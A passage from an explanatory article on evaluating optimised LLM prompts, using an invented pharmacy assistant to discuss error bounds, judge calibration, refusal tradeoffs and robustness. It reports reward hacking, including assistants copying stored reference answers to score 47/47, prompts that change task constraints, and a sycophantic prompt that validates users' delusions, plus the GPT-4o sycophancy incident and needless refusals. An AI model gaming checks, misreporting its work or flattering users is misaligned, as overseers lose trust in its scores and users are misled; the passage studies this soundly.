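Suppose the invented pharmacy's team repairs the prompt and the pharmacist writes 60 fresh safety questions. This time the assistant makes no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors is p and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

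p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 questions, the limit is about 4.9%, so the team can't rule out about 490 harmful replies among its 10,000 monthly conversations about medicine safety.

Drug regulators use the same approximation, known as the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age range, as long as n is the number of patients in the subgroup. Likewise, the invented pharmacy's other 940 questions don't count towards n when calculating the limit for medicine safety.

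Kaur calculates that a limit of 1% requires 299 questions without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. If there is one failure, the 1 in 1,000 limit requires about 4,700 questions. After fixing that failure, the team would need new questions.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. Kaur also measures how strongly a result without failures favours one rate over another. Sixty questions without a failure are only about 1.35 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so a team that was unsure which rate was true should remain unsure. It takes 458 questions without a failure to make the result ten times as likely at the lower rate. The largest of the eight safety benchmarks in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items, and Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for fairly common harms but far too small for rare ones.

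These numbers assume independent questions, and test writers often produce variations on a theme. If a test consists of groups of m similar questions, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,995 questions are worth about 880, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Asking one question many times has a similar effect. The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health test say a lot about two scenarios and little about the hundreds of other emergencies that a patient might describe.

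Another approach is to count near misses, which need a smaller test because they are more common than serious errors. The invented pharmacy's judge could flag every reply that recommends a painkiller without asking about other medicines, whether or not the omission would have hurt anyone. The team would then need evidence that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries. The results would also cover only questions like the ones the pharmacist writes, so the team would still need recorded conversations to estimate the rate in real traffic.

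### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Few companies can pay a pharmacist to write 3,000 questions for every release. Several research groups have tried to use smaller tests to estimate how often rare failures happen. These estimates rely on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that gets a safe reply once might get a dangerous one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts.

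In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words with some randomness and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how a model will behave over many more questions than were tested. For each test question, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, then convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ tends to fall linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, which lets them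 estimate the highest p among 100,000 questions from a test of 1,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a team trying to keep a rate below 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, that the straight line continues beyond the data, and that ten questions are enough to determine its slope. Most of the published tests tracked the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is much easier to measure than whether a free-form reply is harmful.

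Angell and colleagues found a faster way to estimate each question's probability. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample replies from that version and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. With k sampled replies, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing reply xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's. A harmful reply that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write therefore counts as only a thousandth of a failure. This matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

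The method requires a judge that reliably recognises harm and access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among rewordings they had set aside, but they chose these at random, so most were similar to rewordings used to make the prediction. Predicting the worst case for entirely new topics would be a harder test.

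*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for even rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that removing the correlations between a model's internal activations does not make them independent, and that the resulting distortion mostly leads to overestimates of these probabilities. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, although it could block a good release. For the invented pharmacy, all these methods are better suited to finding dangerous questions than to proving that a limit holds.

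### When the worst slice becomes the score

A team with many slices may want to summarise them in one number, usually the score of the worst-performing slice. In November 2026, Marchenko and Somov examined how well this works for optimised prompts. They ran several optimisers, including GEPA, on three yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 3 12B and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly.

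In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and each of the eight slices contains comments that mention a particular identity. The best of 36 prompts raised the score on the worst slice by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been better than the seed prompt, the best would still have gained 2.7 points on average by chance. Selection bias is greater for the worst-slice score than for the whole-test score because each slice contains only part of the test, which makes its score noisier. Across the three benchmarks, chance alone produced a gain about three times as large in the worst slice as in the whole test.

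In the test of toxic comments in six languages, comparing only the lowest scores would miss a statistically significant gain on Amharic. One prompt written by GEPA raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. Accuracy on German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a drop that could be due to chance, and German became the weakest language. The lowest score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

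Dividing a test into more slices also makes real differences harder to detect. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. On the whole test, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the seed. Marchenko and Somov then divided the same examples at random into ten groups, without changing any of the model's answers, and looked at the worst group. The typical number of significant gains fell to zero, because each group had only a tenth of the examples, which made the margins of error about three times as wide. Small slices can hide a real loss in the same way. If the invented pharmacy's team split its 60 safety questions into six topics of ten, it could easily miss a fall that is obvious across all 60.

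Marchenko and Somov suggest seven checks, the first six of which need only the answers already collected:

1. Score the whole test without slices, to see whether the prompt changed the model's answers and whether it improved them.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups in place of the real ones.
3. Compare the best prompt's gain with the gain that chance would give the best of that many prompts.
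4. Resample the test items and count how often the same slice comes out worst.
5. Try a different number of slices, and report the margin of error.
6. Report the gain on the slice that was worst under the seed, next to the change in the minimum.
7. Run the prompt on a second model, since a gain may not survive the move.

The study covers only three classification tasks, and its results were hard to foresee. Of the 18 predictions Marchenko and Somov registered in advance, five held fully and nine failed. But the sixth check takes no extra resources and would be worth running on any set of slices. In the invented pharmacy's medicine-safety slice, the third check matters less because the team chose both the slice and the prompt before scoring these questions.

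### Refusing more often and refusing the right requests

The safe reply to some requests is a refusal, for example when a customer asks for opioids without a prescription. A new prompt can make the assistant refuse more of these requests either by making it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones or just by making it more likely to refuse anything that sounds risky.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the assistant refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then

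d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the assistant's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it has a lower threshold for refusing.

Suppose the invented pharmacy's seed prompt refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, while a new prompt refuses 90% and 20%. Both prompts distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones equally well, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.12. Only the criterion (c) has changed, from 0.22 to −0.22, so the new prompt refuses more of both kinds. A test containing only unsafe requests would show the ten-point gain but not the extra refusals of safe requests. If 100 of the 10,000 monthly conversations about medicine safety contain an unsafe request, the new prompt would refuse 10 more unsafe requests and 990 more safe ones.

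System prompts seem to act mainly on the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. In every model, c was lower under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. More explicit instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, without reliably changing d′. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the most explicit prompts could include a rule to refuse when in doubt. Three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results are better evidence about the ten open models.

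These prompts were handwritten, and an optimiser may sometimes do better. Marchenko and Somov compared their GEPA prompts with versions of the seed that changed only the rule for doubtful cases. On Amharic, the GEPA prompt with the 6.1-point gain scored 5.1 points higher than the best of these edits at a similar rate of false alarms, so its gain did not come only from flagging more comments. On CivilComments, many prompts shifted the balance between missed toxic comments and false alarms, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test.

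A team therefore has to score both harmful compliance, where the assistant helps with a request it should refuse, and needless refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both errors. Making a single model refuse more readily reduces harmful compliance and increases needless refusal, but models differ so much in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that one rate can't be used to predict the other. The study's two judges mostly agreed about needless refusals but often disagreed about harmful compliance,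 so the harmful compliance rate depends more on who does the scoring.

Needless refusals also affect some groups more than others. In a test about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In medicine, a needless refusal can cause harm, because a parent who gets no answer about a child's dose may guess. The pharmacist at the invented pharmacy could write the refusal questions in similar pairs, to test whether the model refuses only the request it should. For example, one customer asks for opioids without a prescription, and another, whose prescribed opioids will run out on Saturday, asks what to do until the surgery opens on Monday.

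## Prompts that exploit the scoring rule, and what human reviewers catch

Every result the invented pharmacy's team has so far depends on a language model acting as judge. The judge makes mistakes, and fluent, confident wording may lead it to pass a wrong reply. An optimiser keeps instructions that score well, whether they make replies more accurate or just produce more wrong replies that the judge passes. Researchers call the latter reward hacking, which means raising a score through a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task better.

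The optimiser doesn't have to know that the flaw exists. Let Q(p) be the share of replies under prompt p that a careful pharmacist would accept, and E(p) the judge's net error. The score is then

S(p) = Q(p) + E(p)

and a rise in S can come from either term. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an error of the same size on every output is harmless, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The trouble comes from errors that vary with the prompt, since the optimiser selects for them. Fresh questions remove the luck from a winning score, but they don't remove this error, because the same judge marks them.

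### What optimisers have found

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt optimisers for contract review and code assessment. One judge compared the assistant's explanations with a reference explanation and gave heavy weight to certain terms. The optimiser added an instruction to start every explanation with a set preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant became no more precise at finding defects.

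The flaw can also lie in the code around the judge. When Wahi used an optimiser on a judge's prompt, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. A flat 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the broken prompt scored best. In another case, a bug had labelled a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the assistant's prompt, which made its replies match the wrong label.

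Some assistants with file access opened saved results from earlier tests and copied the reference answers, scoring 47 out of 47. Without file access, the score was 32. The cheating was discovered because one of the 47 reference answers was faulty, and no honest reading of the contract could have produced it. Wahi now plants questions with faulty reference answers so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The invented pharmacy could do the same with a reference answer that names a delivery firm it has never used, as long as it keeps the question out of the training items, where the optimiser would learn the false answer.

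This is one engineer's account of private systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it is good evidence that these failures happen and poor evidence of how often. Outsiders can take advantage of the same weakness, since corrupted feedback can make an optimiser produce unsafe prompts, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

### Calibrating a judge against people

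To calibrate a judge, a team has people mark a sample of replies with the same marking guide, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compares the two sets of marks. Raw agreement can be flattering. If 80% of replies are right, a judge that passed everything would agree with the pharmacist 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both markers kept their pass rates but chose which replies to pass at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

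Most teams calibrate the judge on replies from the seed prompt, before optimisation. Suppose the pharmacist at the invented pharmacy marks both prompts' replies to the 1,000 fresh questions and gets these results.

| Invented pharmacy's replies | Seed prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacist accepts | 800 | 800 |
| Accepted replies that the judge passes | 760 | 760 |
| Pharmacist rejects | 200 | 200 |
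| Rejected replies that the judge passes | 40 | 70 |
| Judge's score | 80% | 83% |
| Agreement between judge and pharmacist | 92% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.64 |

With the seed prompt, the judge fails 40 good replies and passes 40 bad ones, so its mistakes cancel and its score is exactly right. The new prompt is no better than the seed, but its wrong replies are more persuasive, so the judge passes 30 more of them, which accounts for the whole three-point gain. The judge's agreement with the pharmacist falls only from 92% to 89%, a drop the team could easily dismiss. The team should repeat the calibration after optimisation, separately for each prompt, and check how often the judge passes replies that the pharmacist rejects.

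Marking all 2,000 replies is a lot of work for a pharmacist. The three-point gain in the judge's scores comes entirely from the 200 questions on which it gave the two prompts different marks, so the pharmacist can start with those 400 replies. Marking the replies to a random sample of the other 800 questions would show whether the judge also missed differences there.

Wahi's field report describes a judge of code quality whose calibration didn't carry over to the full benchmark. On a five-point scale, the judge exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 folders used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of all 54 folders. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is probably part of the cause. But senior engineers had scored only the 15 tuning folders, and another language model, tuned to imitate them, had scored the other 39. The judge therefore matched 12 of the 15 human scores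 and 16 of the 39 model-written ones, so the drop could partly reflect the change in scorer.

The judge's errors also tended to be too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under heavy use, where the human expert gave 1. It praised the error handling in another program as defensive, though that program discarded every error without reporting it. Four rewrites of the scoring guide didn't help. The judge matched 25 of the 54 reference scores at the start and between 23 and 25 after each rewrite. It then matched 28 when Wahi made it write its reasons before its score, the same fix Liu and colleagues made to the faulty GSM8K prompt. An improvement this small could be chance, but the change takes almost no effort.

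### Prompts that change the task

An optimiser can also pass an automatic check by changing what the prompt asks for. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) studies this with 148 difficult requests from IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints, such as a word limit, can be verified by a program. Its optimiser, also called PrefPO, has a language model compare the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, then rewrites the losing prompt. The paper compares it with TextGrad, an older optimiser that revises a prompt in response to a model's criticism. PrefPO's final prompts passed all 20 repeated runs on 82.4% of the requests, and TextGrad's did so on 84.5%.

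Some of these prompts changed the request. One turned "at least 50" sentences into exactly 65. Others cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the original request allowed. The output still passes the check, but a user who wanted nearly 300 words gets at most 200. A language model judge flagged this kind of gaming in 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's.

The same judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had touched. If it wrongly flags optimised prompts at that rate when they don't game the scoring rule, and never misses real gaming, the true shares of gamed prompts are about 84% and 28%. The difference between the optimisers is still large, but no person checked the flags, and Singhal and colleagues were promoting PrefPO. People could also disagree about where a sensible safety margin ends and gaming begins. Singhal and colleagues did not test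 GEPA in this experiment because it writes one prompt for many requests, and they were optimising each request separately. Telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes reduced its flagged share to 31%, but the share of requests that passed all 20 runs fell to 75.7%.

### Exploits in plain English

People can read a prompt, which gives it one advantage over a trained model. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built three environments with deliberately flawed rewards to test how much this helps.

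| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replying to users who ask whether a delusional idea is true | Agreeing with users who trust AI and correcting those who don't |
| Word Chain | Linking two words through common phrases, then listing possible faults in each link | Leaving out the faults, because the judge reads them and marks the links down |

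They ran GEPA on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and, separately, trained the same model with reinforcement learning. Wherever the model exploited the flaw, GPT-5 judged whether the text available to a reviewer stated the exploit. That text was the system prompt for GEPA and the reasoning written before the answer for the trained model. Among models that exploited the flaw often, the optimised prompts stated the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did in all three environments. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where the rates were 93% for prompts and 1% for reasoning.

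That 93% comes from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser to look for exploits. They did this in most of their experiments because the models writing the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting any. With ordinary GEPA, which lacks this instruction, the figure was 32%, from a single run. In Word Chain and Targeted Sycophancy, the optimiser found the exploit much less often without the instruction, which is mildly reassuring for teams that never ask for one. In Hinted MMLU, the instruction made almost no difference.

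The comparison also favours prompts by design. All three exploits are simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning about them first, so its written reasoning reveals little. Biddulph and Carroll expect written reasoning to be about as informative as a prompt for complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks.

An earlier post on these experiments, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, includes one of the sycophantic prompts. The prompt tells the assistant to search its memory of the user's past conversations and classify the user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer". A Skeptic consults doctors or lawyers and checks facts, and the assistant should explain to them that their suspicion is a delusion or a reaction to stress. A Believer acts on advice "without review", and the assistant should tell them that their suspicion is true. In the sample reply for Believers,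 the assistant agrees that companies hide tracking chips in materials and adds, "You are not paranoid".

Anyone who read that prompt would stop its release, but someone who read only a handful of replies might not, because the replies to sceptics are sensible and each reply looks like an answer to one person's question.

Human reviewers also caught exploits that the judge, GPT-5, missed. Two annotators, working independently of each other and of GPT-5, reviewed 15 prompts from the sycophantic environment. Each found that 11 prompts stated the exploit, while GPT-5 found 8. The three it missed based agreement on the topic or tone of a belief instead of the user's trust. One told the assistant to treat worries about surveillance as "real, credible threats".

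Across 120 items of several kinds, GPT-5 matched the annotators' labels 88% of the time (κ = 0.76), and the annotators matched each other 93% of the time (κ = 0.85). Judging a trained model's reasoning was harder. The two annotators' kappa was only 0.33 on the reasoning from Targeted Sycophancy. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 changed 18% of the verdicts on reasoning but only 4% of those on prompts. A prompt usually contains an explicit instruction, whereas a model's reasoning may describe agreeing with a user without giving the motive.

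The length of optimised prompts makes them harder to review. Biddulph and Carroll had a model propose passages to delete, then scored the shortened prompts. In every environment, prompts could lose more than half their length, keep at least 95% of the reward and still state the exploit as often as before. Deleting the unneeded text would make review much easier, particularly for prompts like the 195-line GEPA prompt described earlier.

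### What remains after deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll used a language model, instead of a person, to delete the offending instructions and keep the rest. In all three environments, the edited prompts reduced exploitation and improved results on the true task, which was scored separately from the flawed reward. In Word Chain, the share of replies that exploited the flaw fell from 47% to 25%, and the average true score rose from 0.39 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

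The editor had a description of the exact exploit to look for. When it had only a general definition of cheating, the results were similar in two of the three environments, but in Word Chain the exploitation rate fell only from 47% to 43%. The editor left in the instruction "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that every user in this environment asks for a critique. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, so reviewers should read the prompt alongside real user messages.

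Wording left in a prompt after an edit can also bring the behaviour back, even if it doesn't mention cheating. In one form of Hinted MMLU, the hint is a fake Python script that appears to grade the answer. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* reports that calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" still made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A team that edits an optimised prompt, even just by deleting a paragraph, therefore needs to test it again.

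Faults that the model already had are harder to find by reading the prompt, because the optimiser did not need to add instructions that cause them. In an early version of Word Chain, Qwen rarely criticised its own links whatever its instructions, so the optimised prompts did not need to forbid criticism. The invented pharmacy's model might already tend to agree with customers who have decided to take two medicines together. If the judge rewards that habit, the optimiser can leave it in place without adding anything to the prompt, so reviewers have to read the model's replies as well.

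### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release mistake OpenAI made in April 2025 shows what can happen when reviewers notice a problem that doesn't appear in the scores. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

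Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

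Nobody had asked these testers to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally, and its published guidelines discourage the behaviour, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague objection, and it later described its decision to go with the numbers as "the wrong call". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the choice came naturally to researchers, whose work is largely to improve measurable scores.

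By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer to be agreed with, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also lists such ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests. The live test could therefore favour sycophantic answers too, so it could hardly have served as an independent check on the training.

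This release was a model update with new weights rather than an optimised prompt, although Lambert notes that OpenAI changed the system prompt too. The lesson still applies, because a scoring rule that favours agreement will favour it whether the optimiser changes weights or instructions, as Wahi's comparison of the two explains. Biddulph and Carroll's optimiser wrote sycophantic prompts when the reward favoured them. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair also mitigated much of the harm through the system prompt alone, which suggests that a prompt can greatly increase or reduce this behaviour.

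It is unclear whether OpenAI should simply have trusted its testers, because it doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Lambert observes that odd-seeming models are common and that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. If testers object to most releases, the team learns very little from an objection. A team therefore needs a way to turn a vague objection into something it can check before release.

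### Designing a review that can stop a release

A good first check is a blind comparison, in which the reviewer sees a customer's message and two replies, one from each prompt, in random order and without labels. This keeps the team's hopes for the new prompt from influencing the verdict. Small differences can still be due to chance. For example, the invented pharmacy's reviewers might prefer the new prompt's reply in 60 of 100 pairs, but two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

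Asking reviewers only which reply is better would repeat OpenAI's mistake, since they can enjoy flattery as much as users do. They should also answer narrower questions about each reply, such as whether it could harm someone and whether it leaves out anything the customer needs. Flattery is easiest to spot by comparing the replies to two messages that contain the same facts and differ only in attitude. One customer of the invented pharmacy might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a blood thinner, while another might write that they have taken both for years and are sure it's fine. Both should get the same warning about bleeding.

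Reviewers need a random sample of replies and a separate targeted set. The random sample shows how common a fault is, but it will contain few dangerous cases. The targeted set can cover the safety slices, questions where the judge's marks changed, and customers who argue with the assistant. The team should report the two sets separately, because the targeted set, chosen for its difficulty, will make faults look more common than they are.

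Reviewers should also record the reason for each objection. A note that the assistant "felt off" is too vague to test. If the note says the assistant agreed with a customer who proposed doubling a dose, the pharmacist can write 50 similar questions and find out how often it happens. Over several releases, the team could also learn from these notes which objections were justified, information that is missing from OpenAI's account.

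Finally, someone must have the authority to stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. The invented pharmacy could likewise let its pharmacist block a release over medicine safety. A written objection would halt the release until the team had tested it, and the pharmacist, not the team that wrote the prompt, would decide whether the results were good enough.

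Reviewers will disagree, sometimes widely. In the PrefPO study, Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers at their company to rate 20 optimised prompts for readability, specification quality and ease of maintenance. Each prompt received three blind ratings. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60, but agreement between raters was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.17. The raters all worked with prompts daily but received no training for the task. The two annotators in Biddulph and Carroll's study agreed much better, probably because they had detailed definitions and were looking for a specific behaviour. The PrefPO raters judged the prompts' quality, not whether they exploited the checks, so their ratings can't confirm the 85.8% and 37.2% figures.

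How a team combines its reviewers' opinions matters as much as how many reviewers it has. Suppose that three reviewers at the invented pharmacy each have a 60% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others. A majority will notice it 65% of the time, but at least one will notice it 94% of the time. Acting on a single objection also means rejecting more good replies. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good replies, again independently, at least one will object to 27% of them. A sensible compromise is to let one objection trigger a second look instead of an automatic veto. Averaging the reviewers' scores would hide the kind of minority concern that OpenAI overlooked.

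Fatigue can also affect reviewers' verdicts. It probably doesn't explain the disagreement among the PrefPO raters, who had only three or four prompts each and expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes, but it could affect a pharmacist marking 400 replies in an afternoon. The team can measure the effect by repeating 20 early replies near the end of the session, in a new order, and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, the team should shorten the sessions and have someone mark the later replies again.

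## Whether the gain survives a change of model, wording or surrounding instructions

So far, the invented pharmacy's team has compared its two prompts using one version of the model, one wording of each question and one reply per question. A robustness check repeats the comparison after changing one thing, which may be something that ought not to matter, such as the spelling of a word, or something that will change in use, such as the model version. The team should run both prompts each time, because a misspelt drug name might lower both scores by four points and leave the gain unchanged.

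The table lists six such checks, with failures that the invented pharmacy might see.

| Check | What the team varies | What it measures | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Share of questions right every time | A customer asks twice and gets two different doses |
| Input wording | Paraphrases and typos in the customer's message | Replies whose mark changes | A question about "paracetemol" gets no dose warning |
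| Formatting | Headings, spacing and order in the prompt | Gap between the best and worst format | The gain vanishes when a developer swaps bullets for numbers |
| Conversation length | Number of earlier messages, and pauses between them | Share of rules still obeyed at the end | By the twelfth message, the assistant ignores the warfarin mentioned in the first |
| Other lines in the prompt | One line, added or removed | Change in score on a wide set of tests | A length limit crowds out a safety warning |
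| Model version | The model, with both prompts unchanged | Gain over the seed on the new model | The optimised prompt does worse than the seed |

### Repeated runs

A language model can give different replies to the same question even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, is set to zero. Tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. An agent's later steps depend on the words already generated, so two runs can take different approaches to the same task.

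Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software faults, in twelve configurations. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time.

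The invented pharmacy's three-point gain on fresh questions had an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points, which already allows for this kind of randomness if it affects each of the 1,000 questions separately. Repeated runs show whether the errors always fall on the same questions. An assistant that is right 83% of the time might fail on the same 170 questions in every run, and the pharmacist could then read them and look for a cause. Or it might have an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case only 39% of questions would get five right replies in a row and there would be no particular topic to fix. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, draws the same distinction and recommends routinely running each task several times.

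Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency across T tasks as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. If every question at the invented pharmacy had an 83% chance of a right reply, C would be 0.44. An estimate from only five runs is too high on average (a question with an even chance would average 0.2), so a team should give both prompts the same number of runs.

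Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One of the two benchmarks, a simulation of airline customer service, had only 26 usable tasks, so small differences between models mean little. However, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) also found that results varied on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five identical runs, even excluding runs that broke down for technical reasons.

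A team can compare two prompts by counting the questions the model gets right in every run with each prompt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to such counts, comparing the tasks that became reliable with those that stopped being reliable. If the invented pharmacy's model answers a question about insulin correctly five times out of five with the seed prompt but only three times out of five with the new one, that counts as a loss, although most of the new replies are still right. Reporting only the best run would hide this loss. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score on an expenses task, 0.80, but Qwen's was not repeatable.

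### Paraphrases, typos and formatting

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task. They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and capped the result at 1. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but sensitivity to paraphrasing varied a lot between models. The newest models were modestly better.

A ratio of averages can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the invented pharmacy adds typos to its 60 safety questions, and the new prompt gets 54 right both before and after. The ratio is 1, but five replies may have gone from right to wrong while five others went from wrong to right. The team should count these changes and compare them with the number that occur when it runs the original wording twice, since some replies change even when the wording doesn't. The pharmacist should also read the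 paraphrases, because a changed reply is not an error if the new wording needs a different answer. For example, "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "How much ibuprofen should I take?" may need different answers.

Researchers have studied changes to the prompt's wording for longer. *PromptRobust* (2023) found that the models of that time performed poorly when prompts contained typos, synonyms or changes of style. More recently, Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, examined 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance was associated with lower variance. Part of that link is arithmetic, because a score near 100% has little room to vary. They also found that technical terms and explicit instructions about what to do made prompts more stable. This is mildly encouraging for optimised prompts, which tend to contain plenty of both.

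Even punctuation can affect a model's accuracy. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied capital letters, separators, spacing and the labels on answer options, and measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

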